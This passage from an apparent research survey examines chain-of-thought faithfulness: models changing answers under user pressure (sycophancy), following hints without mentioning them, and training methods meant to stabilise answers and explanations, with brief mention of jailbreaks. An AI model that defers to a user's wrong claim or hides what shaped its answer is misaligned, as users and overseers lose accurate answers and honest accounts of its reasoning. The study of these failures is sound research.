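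Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested wording more systematically but did not measure mention rates. They showed five models images with questions, such as what time a clock shows, and added a user message asserting a wrong answer. They wrote four versions of each of five kinds of message and used only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure. The table shows how often the answer changed to agree with the user.

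| Kind of message | Lowest of four wordings | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 47.3% | 68.3% | 60.4% |
| Claims expertise | 36.4% | 52.1% | 46.1% |
| Claims that others agree | 25.5% | 43.1% | 34.2% |
| Expresses certainty | 26.1% | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Expresses a belief | 24.6% | 32.5% | 27.8% |

To compare the two sources of variation, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The standard deviation between kinds of message was 0.94, which is 2.1 times the 0.45 between wordings of the same kind. Starting from a rate of 40%, an increase of one standard deviation gives 51% for wordings and 63% for kinds of message.

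The kind of pressure matters more than the wording, but the wording still accounts for almost a fifth of the combined variance (0.45² out of 0.94² + 0.45²). The lowest and highest rates in the first row come from "It's" and "The correct answer is", each followed by the same wrong answer. Islam and colleagues could only partly rank the three weakest kinds of message because the differences between wordings were too large. They nevertheless conclude that the kind of pressure drives the effect, rather than the wording.

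These results cover explanations as well as answers. Judges compared each chain with the one the model had written without pressure to decide whether the user's claim had corrupted the reasoning. The average rates for the reasoning were within about three points of those for the answers. But these rates don't distinguish chains in which the model openly defers to the user from those in which it defers without mentioning the user.

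A change in how often models follow a hint can also change the mention rate, because the test keeps only the cases where the answer changes. Suppose a mild hint changes 40 answers and 28 of the chains mention it, a rate of 70%. A blunter wording changes the same 40 answers plus another 20, and only two of the 20 additional chains mention it. The rate drops to 30/60, or 50%, even though nothing has changed in the original 40 cases. To separate this effect from a real change in the explanations, an experimenter would have to compare mention rates on the questions where both wordings changed the answer. None of these studies did this.

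### Omission and fabrication

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an unmentioned hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and any readable account has to leave some of them out. On this view, the test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as false.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. The judge model was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. For every 100 mentions it reported, there were therefore about 116 real ones (36 divided by 0.31), so the overall rate is roughly right, but the judgments of individual chains are unreliable.

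The researchers then sampled 128 replies to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k replies that followed the hint would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability was close to 90% for one model with k = 16 and stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpret the increase with k as a sign that individual explanations were merely incomplete.

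The probability that a model mentions the hint at least once increases with the number of attempts, unless it never mentions the hint. A model that mentions the hint at random in 10% of its replies has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The increase shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally sees only one reply. When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, the small models hardly improved with more attempts.

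A better argument for the explanations is that a hint can affect the answer through an explanation that doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by swapping chains between prompts. In the apple example, suppose the model gives 27 a probability of 0.10 given the plain question and its original chain.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of 27 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | 0.10 | |
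| With the teacher's hint | Original | 0.30 | Direct: 0.20 |
| Plain | Written under the hint (23 − 2 = 21, 21 + 6 = 27) | 0.45 | Indirect: 0.35 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the method. The indirect effect is the part of the hint's influence that passes through the chain. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was positive for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the professor. Results for two larger models were more mixed. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of a metadata hint was negative, which means the chains made the hinted answer less likely.

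Islam and colleagues did a similar swap in the opposite direction. They took answers that had become wrong under all five kinds of pressure, left the user's message in the prompt, and replaced the model's chain with the correct one it had written without pressure. On mathematical problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4% did. The chain clearly affects the answer on the mathematical problems, but some of the recovery may be simple copying, because a correct chain brings the model close to the correct answer.

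These experiments are evidence that such explanations sometimes influence the model's answer, rather than always being added after the model has chosen it. The explanations can still be incomplete. In the apple example, misreading 20 as 2 does lead to 27, but the explanation doesn't show why the model misread the number.

It is also uncertain whether a model could report that a hint changed its answer. Responses to Mehta's follow-up question show that models can find a hint in the prompt, but this is easier than detecting whether it changed their answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences. If so, the hint would not take effect at any single step, and the model might have nothing definite to report.

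Whether a chain that omits the hint also contains false statements depends partly on whether the hint is correct. If the teacher had suggested 9, the correct answer, a model could follow the hint and still write valid arithmetic. This may help explain a result from Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A chain that argues for 27 must contain an error or an unsupported leap, but the error need not be a fabrication. The hint may have made the misreading more likely, and the chain may then accurately report the arithmetic that followed. A user who checked the chain could find the mistake, but would not learn that the model would answer 9 if the teacher's opinion were removed from the prompt.

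## Reducing the sensitivity

To get consistent replies to every wording of the apple question, a user can let the model reason for longer, combine its answers to several versions, or change the prompt. A developer can also train the model to treat the versions alike. Most tests of these methods check only the answers, which can become more stable while the explanations vary as much as before.

### A bound on how far the output can move

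In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how much an edit to the prompt can affect a model after a given number of reasoning steps. They assume that each step is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If the multiple is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2.

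They represent the prompt as a list of numbers, x, and the model's internal state after step k as hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x). Each step therefore uses both the previous state and the original prompt. Two constants, γ and C, limit the effect of changing them:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

If an edit changes the prompt by δ, the change in the state after K steps, ε_K, satisfies

‖ε_K‖ ≤ (Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

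Here A is the largest possible change after the first step, relative to the size of the edit. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, so each step shrinks the change carried over from the previous one. But each step also uses the edited prompt again, which adds at most C‖δ‖. As K grows, the bound approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ).

For example, with γ = 0.5, C = 1 and A = 4, the bound is 3 times the size of the edit after one step, 2.5 times after two and 2.25 times after three, and it approaches 2 times as steps are added. Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of an input change but never eliminate it.

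However, their definitions don't allow A to be 4 in this example. Both versions of the prompt start from the same blank state, so the difference after the first step comes only from the prompt and can't exceed C‖δ‖. A is therefore at most 1, and with A = 1 the bound rises from 1.5 to 1.75 and then 1.875. In general, the bound falls with more steps only if A is greater than C/(1 − γ), which is impossible when A is at most C. A bound above zero also doesn't prove that some disturbance must remain, because the actual change may be much smaller.

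The researchers then derived γ and C for a simplified form of attention. The result depends on the norms, or lengths, of two vectors: the prompt's embedding (at most Rₓ) and the internal state (at most R_h). If the output can move by R without changing the answer, then after many steps the model is guaranteed to tolerate an edit of size

R(1 − γ) / (η + qR_h²), where γ = √(η² + 4q²Rₓ²R_h²)

The constant η is the share of the state that each step carries forward, and q depends on the training data. A larger norm for either vector raises γ, which reduces the tolerance.

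This model leaves out much of a real language model, including the softmax function that turns attention scores into weights, the layers that rescale internal states, and the feed-forward networks between attention layers. Wang and colleagues derive a similar bound with softmax but discuss the other parts only informally. The analysis also omits the choice of each token, which can magnify a tiny change in probability.

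Even a perfect bound of this kind would apply only to the output. A chain that subtracts the 20 first and one that adds the 6 first could end in nearly the same state, so ε_K can be small even when the explanations differ.

### Testing the bound

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues gave four models between 11 and 29 different instructions for each of three question sets. They measured fluctuation, or disagreement among the final answers, as entropy divided by its maximum. For example, if 16 prompts split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 4, so the fluctuation is 0.25.

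Fluctuation generally fell as chains grew longer, then levelled off when the researchers asked for up to 16 steps. It rose with the size of the input change (correlation 0.62), the norm of the input (0.51) and, more weakly, the norm of the internal state (0.23). These correlations are calculated across all four models together, so they may partly reflect differences between models. For example, an older model could have both larger embeddings and less stable answers without one causing the other.

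A supplementary test gives limited evidence about what happened to the explanations. The researchers embedded the replies and measured the embeddings' average distance from their mean, which they call semantic variability.

| Model | Answer fluctuation on MATH | Semantic variability on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.475 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.366 | 0.777 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.158 | 0.669 |
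| Qwen3-8B | 0.097 | 0.653 |

Qwen3-8B's answers mostly agreed, so its semantic variability of 0.653 must come largely from other text in the replies, presumably the reasoning. Its answer fluctuation is 80% lower than Llama-2-7B's, but its semantic variability is only 23% lower. The two scales differ, and embeddings are a crude measure of reasoning, but the explanations seem much less stable than one would expect from the answers.

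The researchers also used the theory to choose the prompt with the smallest product of the two norms for each question. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on difficult science questions to 32.3%, compared with at most 27.6% for three existing methods. On MATH, the gain over the best of them was only 0.2 points. The test did not measure stability.

### Voting across versions

Majority voting normally combines several replies to one prompt. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) instead combined replies to different versions of a mathematics problem. The versions covered eight orders of the worked examples, five wordings (the original and four set-ups in which the model rewrote the question) and eight languages.

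Their measure of agreement is essentially Flouro and Chadwick's semantic stability, the average share of replies that give the most common answer. They call their measure reasoning consistency, but it compares only the answers. The vote then selects the most common answer to each question.

Reordering the examples had little effect, with a consistency above 0.9 for all 12 models on grade-school problems. Consistency was lower across wordings and lowest across languages. The table shows how voting changed accuracy on 500 competition problems.

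| Model | One prompt | Eight orders | Five wordings | Eight languages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 48.0% | 50.2% | 47.2% | 53.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% | 45.0% | 51.0% | 44.4% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-22B | 42.6% | 48.2% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.6% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.2% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 75.2% | 78.8% |

Voting helped in every case, but any kind of voting would probably produce some of the gain. Lai and colleagues compared voting across languages with ordinary majority voting in English on the grade-school problems. Llama-3.1 did slightly worse with several languages than with English alone, and Qwen2.5 did better only with 16 or more replies. The method also needed roughly 8 to 16 replies to beat a single greedy one, so it takes much more computation.

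Rewriting questions can also lower accuracy. When Qwen2.5-72B was given only its own rewrites of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 23.8%. The researchers inspected the rewritten questions and found that they could lose information, so the edits did not always preserve the meaning.

In one problem, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days, for 16 weeks. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 272 hours in nine of 11 languages, but in English it counted only 10 hours a week and answered 160, and in Bengali it counted 7 and answered 112. A vote across the languages gives an English-speaking user the right number, but the English explanation still leads to the wrong one. The correct chains also differ in how they divide up the calculation.

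Voting can benefit from unstable explanations. Lai and colleagues suspect that voting helps more when the solution paths are more diverse, because different paths are less likely to share a mistake. They did not measure that diversity, and they left the consistency of the reasoning paths to future work.

### Training on equivalent questions

Training can address the model's dependence on order directly. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, trained two small Llama models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems. They copied each question, shuffled its facts, added irrelevant ones, and kept the original solution as the target. They call this symmetry-enhanced training because these changes don't affect the correct answer.

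The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic problems. The second method adds alternative reasoning chains for the same question. The third takes a vote among the ordinarily trained model's answers to eight paraphrases.

| Order of facts | Ordinary training | Extra reasoning chains | Voting over paraphrases | Symmetry-enhanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the solution | 77.6% | 79.6% | 64.6% | 80.8% |
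| Random | 43.8% | 44.1% | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Reversed | 37.8% | 32.9% | 62.6% | 80.8% |

Training the model on several explanations of one question did little to reduce the effect of fact order, while training it on several versions of the question almost removed that effect. The training also helped when questions contained more irrelevant facts than the models had seen, with up to 40 per question in the test and at most four in training. For the 3B model, the standard deviation of accuracy across different numbers of irrelevant facts fell from about 31 points to 1.5.

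The improvement is narrow, however. Yao and colleagues tested on the same templates they used in training, and they did not train on paraphrases. On problems one step longer than any in training, accuracy was only about 40% in every order. Because each reordered copy has the same solution, the training probably makes the chains more alike too, but they scored only final answers.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models on paraphrases instead. During training, a model had to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and confirm that it would choose the same option for both. Choi tested each model on three wordings of every question, with the options in eight orders. The score, XParaCon, is based on sᵢ, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings of question i:

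XParaCon = −log₂((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ)

A score of 3 means accuracy varies by an average of 2⁻³, or 12.5 percentage points. The table converts the scores back to points, so lower values mean more consistent answers.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: variation | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
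| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Training made the answers more consistent in five of six cases, but Llama lost 5.3 points of accuracy in mathematics. Llama's gain in consistency may also be partly an artifact of how the questions were chosen. Choi kept only questions on which Llama had been reliably right for some wordings but not for others, and almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on such questions. The questions were not chosen using the other two models' answers, and those models improved less.

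Choi compared answers, not explanations. The training format could also teach a model to write that the paraphrase leads to the same option without working through the paraphrase.

### Reasons for every possible answer

A prompt can also discourage a model from settling on the first explanation it generates. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight demonstrations in the prompt, each with a reason for every possible label. The model then wrote a reason for every label on the test question before choosing one. For the apple question, it would have to give a reason for each of 9, 19, 27 and 49.

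They mainly tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using datasets designed to be ones on which superficial strategies fail. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results, averaged over four random selections of demonstrations and test questions.

| Dataset | No reasons | Reason for one label | Reasons for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 61.1% | 63.9% | 67.6% |
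| PAWS (paraphrase detection) | 65.2% | 63.8% | 70.9% |
| QQP (ordinary paraphrase detection) | 83.7% | 82.8% | 78.9% |

Across five models, having the model argue for every label gave the best accuracy on six to eight of the eight difficult datasets. It did worse on QQP, where the questions came from the same source as the demonstrations. Perhaps arguing for every label sometimes makes a model switch from an easy correct answer to a wrong one.

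These results show better accuracy on different questions, not less sensitivity to edits of one question. The spread across the four selections is a more direct measure of sensitivity to demonstrations. For GPT-4o, the spread was smaller with reasons than without them on seven of the eight difficult datasets, falling from 2.6 to 0.5 points on the first round of ANLI. But the test questions changed along with the demonstrations, and there were only four selections. The researchers did not compare the explanations.

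### Training with and without a hint

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua et al., 2024) aims to reduce the effect of hints like those in the previous section. The method trains a model to give the same response to a question with a hint as it gave without one. The response includes the chain of thought, so the training affects the explanation as well as the answer. The method needs no answer key because the training targets are the model's own responses.

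The researchers tested nine kinds of bias. Training against one also reduced biased reasoning on the other eight, as well as cases in which a coherent chain led to the biased answer. The method requires a version of the prompt without the bias, which isn't always possible. For instance, a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order. The researchers measured how often a bias affects the reasoning, rather than how closely the chains with and without it agree.

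*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares this method, which trains on the model's outputs, with one that trains its internal activations to match across the two prompts. Training on outputs gave better protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), while training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods are meant to change behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show which produces more stable explanations.

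### Repeating the text without reasoning differently

The main objection to such training is that a model can learn to repeat an explanation without changing how it reaches its answer. Suppose a developer trains a model to write "23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9" for every version of the apple question. Its explanations would be consistent, but the model might have learned only to write these steps for any question about a cafeteria. If an edit to the prompt still affected its computation, the fixed explanation would hide this from the user.

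Rewarding explanations directly carries a similar risk, as with the reward for quoting the right passage in *Lost in the Noise*. Tao found that models can answer reordered problems correctly while their internal representations still depend on the order, so consistent output doesn't necessarily mean that a model processes each version the same way.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concludes that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues deserve attention. A model trained this way might rightly ignore a teacher's guess that the answer is 27, but also ignore a teacher who points out a real mistake.

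The detailed results are less clear-cut. The test set had 1,703 items and shared no questions with the training data. For Llama, consistency training reduced answer changes caused by the trained cue more than twice as much as a control form of training did, so the method had an effect of its own. For Gemma, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether it did. Of six estimates of relapse into following the trained cue, two were clearly above the paper's threshold of 0.25, including one of 0.62 for activation training. The other four were inconclusive.

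Yao and colleagues found some evidence that training can change how a model processes a question. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's attention weights which facts in a question were relevant. The classifier did much better after the model had symmetry-enhanced training than after ordinary training or training with extra reasoning chains, so the model's attention had apparently become more informative about relevance. This doesn't prove that the model used the information, but merely memorizing solutions would not obviously cause such a change.

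Another way to answer the objection is to test explanations on prompts outside the training data, where memorized text is of little use. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this with related questions rather than paraphrases. In its example, a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answers that penguins can't. Both answers are correct, but the first explanation implies that the model would say penguins can fly.

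Training a model to avoid such conflicts raised explanation consistency by 10.0% on the four datasets used in training and by 4.5% on seven others. These are relative gains, so a score of 70% would rise to 77% on the training datasets and about 73% on the new ones. The model probably didn't improve on the new datasets by repeating the same text, because the explanations there have to fit different questions. But the gain there is less than half as large, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the training data. A model could also learn to avoid sweeping statements such as "all birds can fly", which would reduce contradictions without changing how it reaches its answers.

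*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tests faithfulness across different forms of explanation. One form lists the words that support the model's judgment, such as "love" in a positive message. Two others require a sentence that contradicts the judgment, either by removing words or changing them. Training the model on the first form also made the other two more faithful, although it had not seen them in training and they require very different text.

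This is harder to explain as repetition, because a memorized list of words can't serve as a sentence with the opposite meaning. But these explanations are short and concern simple classifications, whereas a chain of thought has many steps. A model could also learn to identify the words that matter to a judgment without learning to report how it solved a problem.

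## What sensitivity shows about the model's reasoning

If replacing a word in the apple question with a synonym changes a model's chain of thought but not its answer, at least one of the two chains may seem to misreport how the model found the answer. The two questions are practically identical, as are the answers, so the model presumably solved both questions in the same way, and two conflicting chains can't both be faithful descriptions of that process.

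This argument is weakest where it infers the same process from the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg, who separated faithfulness from plausibility, grouped existing tests of faithfulness by three underlying assumptions. The first, which this argument depends on, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The second is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The third, which matters mainly for explanations that give each word a weight, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent.

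### The argument applied to the four outcomes

The argument is most informative when the answer stays the same but the explanation changes. It fails, though, if the model has two ways of reaching 9, such as subtracting the 20 first or adding the 6 first. A synonym in the prompt that slightly changes the odds of the chain's first word can switch the model from one calculation to the other, and each chain may accurately describe the calculation the model used.

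When small prompt changes alter neither the answer nor the explanation, the argument gives no reason for suspicion, but the explanation may still be a stock text that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts a possible example. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table, including an entry for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described a different method. If it gave the same textbook account however the sum was worded, its explanation would be stable but unfaithful.

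If the explanation stays the same but the answer changes, the explanation must leave something out, because identical steps can't account for both 9 and 27. It may omit only what happened at the end, though, since the arithmetic could accurately record a calculation whose result the model then failed to use. Similarly, in most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictions on reversed comparisons, the facts stayed the same but the final yes or no did not follow from them.

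A faithful explanation should change when the answer changes, since a different answer normally requires different reasoning. But both would also change if the model leaned towards an answer first and then wrote a justification, or if it followed a hint without mentioning it. A change in both is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness unless the experimenter knows what caused the answer to change.

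### How much instability should count

Instability can be evidence of unfaithfulness without proving it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of faithful explanations and 60% of unfaithful ones stay the same after the prompt is paraphrased. Out of 1,000 explanations, half of them faithful, 450 faithful and 300 unfaithful ones would be stable. Faithful explanations would then make up 60% of the 750 stable ones, but only 20% (50) of the 250 unstable ones.

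In this example, instability is much more informative than stability. The probabilities also depend on the share of explanations that are faithful to begin with. If that share were 80%, an unstable explanation would have a 50% chance of being faithful instead of 20%.

The two stability rates matter even more, as the table shows for an even split between faithful and unfaithful explanations.

| Faithful explanations that are stable | Unfaithful explanations that are stable | Probability of faithfulness if stable | Probability of faithfulness if unstable |
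|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 95% | 42% | 86% |

The second and third rows could describe a model that often switches between valid methods. In the last row, most unfaithful explanations are stock text, so a change in the explanation is evidence *for* faithfulness. Training a model to give the same explanation each time could push it towards this case.

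Testing more paraphrases does not necessarily help. Suppose the 60% of unfaithful explanations that survive one paraphrase survive every paraphrase, and the rest survive none, while each faithful explanation has an independent 90% chance of surviving each paraphrase. After five paraphrases, 59% (0.9⁵) of the faithful explanations would never have changed, compared with 60% of the unfaithful ones. Surviving all five would then be practically no evidence of faithfulness, although surviving one had raised the probability of faithfulness to 60%.

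Nobody seems to have measured either rate. That would require a separate way to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and existing tests cover only particular influences, such as a hint. The rates would also depend on the sampling temperature, the type of edit and the measure of similarity.

### Whether the process changes too

Researchers would not need to assume that the process stays the same if they could observe it directly. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) made a rough attempt to do so in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They gave each of 50 mathematics problems two paraphrases, plus an average of 2.6 prompts that asked for different valid methods. Eight open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved every version using greedy decoding.

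The researchers then ran each model over its own solutions again. They recorded how active each component was during the reasoning, and combined this with a measure of how strongly the component's parameters affected the prediction of the text. An algorithm sorted each model's records into 5 to 12 clusters, so that solutions in the same cluster have similar internal activity.

In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in the original question's cluster. Prompts that asked for different methods fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of problems. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of paraphrases and the second is a share of problems. Converting the paraphrase results to a share of problems gives only a range. If 28 of the 100 paraphrases changed cluster, they could belong to between 14 and 28 of the 50 problems.

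| Model | Paraphrases that kept the cluster | Problems where a paraphrase changed it | Problems where a change of method changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 28–56% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 16–32% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 22–44% | 60% |
| Ministral-8B | 82% | 18–36% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 52–100% | 96% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 24–48% | 68% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 70% | 30–60% | 84% |
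| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 72% | 28–56% | 78% |

For every model except Mistral-7B, changing the method had more effect than even the largest effect of rewording. The difference could be as small as eight points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The clusters seem to reflect methods. In a larger set of 3,800 problems, the researchers showed two language models five typical solutions from each cluster. Claude Opus 4.7 found that at least four of the five shared a specific method in 82% of clusters, and GPT-5.4 found this in 77%. For control groups drawn from other clusters, the figures were 6% and 11%.

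This supports the assumption behind the argument, at least for the general method. If rewording usually doesn't change the method, explanations that often describe a new method after rewording are suspicious. Suppose paraphrases changed the described method in 40% of chains but the cluster in only 25%. Then in at least 15% of chains, the description would have changed while the cluster stayed the same. Goudarzi and colleagues did not compare the explanations, so we don't know whether this happens.

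The clusters are also too broad to settle whether the reasoning changed, since subtracting the 20 first and adding the 6 first would probably fall into the same one. Tao found that internal representations track the order of the rules even in models that answer correctly, which suggests that a finer measure would detect more change. The test is also not fully independent of the explanation, because the internal activity depends on the words of the solution. A paraphrase that barely changed the solution's text would probably not change the cluster either.

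### Putting errors into the chain of thought

When an edit to the prompt changes an answer, the written steps may or may not have played a part. An experimenter can check by altering a written step and having the model continue, as in the test from the first section. If the model then gives a different answer more often than it does when continuing from the unedited chain, the written text affects the answer. Le and colleagues ran this type of test, and their chain edits changed answers less often than their question edits did.

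*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school math problems, each with a wrong result in one equation. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. The partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 to get 27 instead of 28. Average accuracy across the models fell from 96.4% to 78.4%. Ministral 3B lost 58 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 56, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none.

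An unchanged answer after such an edit could mean that the model corrected the error or that it never relied on the edited step. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the wrong number a typo and recalculated it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tries to separate these possibilities by inserting errors into chains of thought that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer. A language model then judged whether each continuation ignored the error, corrected it openly or followed it to a wrong answer.

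| Questions | Accuracy without errors | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on harder questions. The type of error doesn't explain this, even though the researchers changed numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two sets. The model followed 64.5% of the errors when they also changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems, but only 6.5% when they inserted wrong statements into GSM8K chains.

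The same written step may therefore affect the answer a great deal when the question is hard for the model and very little when it is easy. A chain of thought is most likely to have no effect on the answer when the question is easy, like the one about apples. If so, rewording the prompt might change the chain without changing the process that produced the 9.

On hard questions, the model might have given some of the wrong answers even without the inserted error, although continuations that went wrong did reuse more of the error's words. The distinction between ignoring and correcting an error is also unreliable. Depending on its instructions, the judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of still-correct continuations as ignoring the error. Human annotators agreed with each other much better, and they reclassified many cases from "corrected" to "ignored".

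The low figure for GSM8K is also hard to reconcile with *Fragile Thoughts*, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost 35 points and Ministral 8B lost 29 on problems from the same collection. The results may differ because those models continued short solutions from the dataset, while Gemma continued its own chain. How much a chain seems to matter depends on its source as well as on the question.

### Irrelevant text and the word "wait"

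Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of thought of nine reasoning models. They used only problems that all the models had solved, made seven kinds of edit at five points in each chain, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. A model passed if at least five of the eight were correct. Most models passed almost every time, even after a false mathematical statement or a paragraph from Wikipedia was inserted. One model wrote that the inserted paragraph was about slavery and the Civil War, while its problem was about a two-digit number, and then continued solving the problem.

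The chains changed substantially even though the answers stayed stable. After the Wikipedia paragraph, every model wrote at least 53% more on average than in its original chain, not counting the inserted text.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much poorer recovery than von Recum and colleagues did. They inserted reasoning about a different question into the thinking of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models could usually identify such a passage as irrelevant when asked, but tended to continue from it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models recovered from short passages less well than smaller models did. Von Recum and colleagues kept the model's own earlier steps, which gave it something to return to, and this may account for much of the difference. A model's ability to recognize an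 irrelevant passage therefore doesn't show that it will ignore the passage when reasoning.

Of the edits von Recum and colleagues tested, paraphrasing the chain so far lowered accuracy most consistently. They had another model do the paraphrasing and checked 100 of the paraphrased chains by hand to confirm that the content was the same. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, for instance with "wait" or "let me check", compared with only 7% in the paraphrased chains. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences. For seven of the nine models, the chains became 22% to 62% shorter.

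The loss of doubt may explain the lower accuracy. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the rewritten text raised the pass rate by up to three points, which suggests that the loss of doubt accounts for at least part of the drop. But the rewriting also replaced everything the model had written up to that point, while the other edits changed only the latest step, so it may have had a larger effect partly because it changed more text.

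A prompt edit could not have revealed this, because it would have changed the question and the whole chain together. The result also makes explanation consistency harder to measure. A reader comparing two chains would probably dismiss "wait" as a matter of style, and a score that ignores wording would not count it. But two chains with the same steps can lead to different answers if only one of them prompts the model to check its work.

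### Shuffled sentences and borrowed explanations

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) tested whether the order of the steps matters once a chain is complete. They had a model write a chain of thought, inserted it into the context of the same model or another one, and asked only for the final answer. The table shows the results for one combination of models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions.

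| Inserted text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Original chain | 84.2% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Words in random order | 69.6% |

Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, and the pattern was similar for the other combinations. Removing sentences that declared the answer also had little effect, so the models weren't simply copying a stated conclusion. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

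If a chain leads to the same answer in any order, two chains that differ only in order may do the same job, which makes a change in order look less serious. But Wang and Wei tested how models use a finished text, not how they produce one, and order could still matter while the model is writing. For example, the step "3 + 6 = 9" contains the answer wherever it stands in a finished chain, but a model that follows this method needs the 3 before it can write the step.

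A chain of thought can also be useful to a model that didn't write it. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, the researchers gave five reasoning models the same chains for 100 medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%. Some of this agreement was on wrong answers. gpt-oss-20B answered 43% of the questions correctly with its own chains, but only 26% with chains from the weaker OpenThinker-7B.

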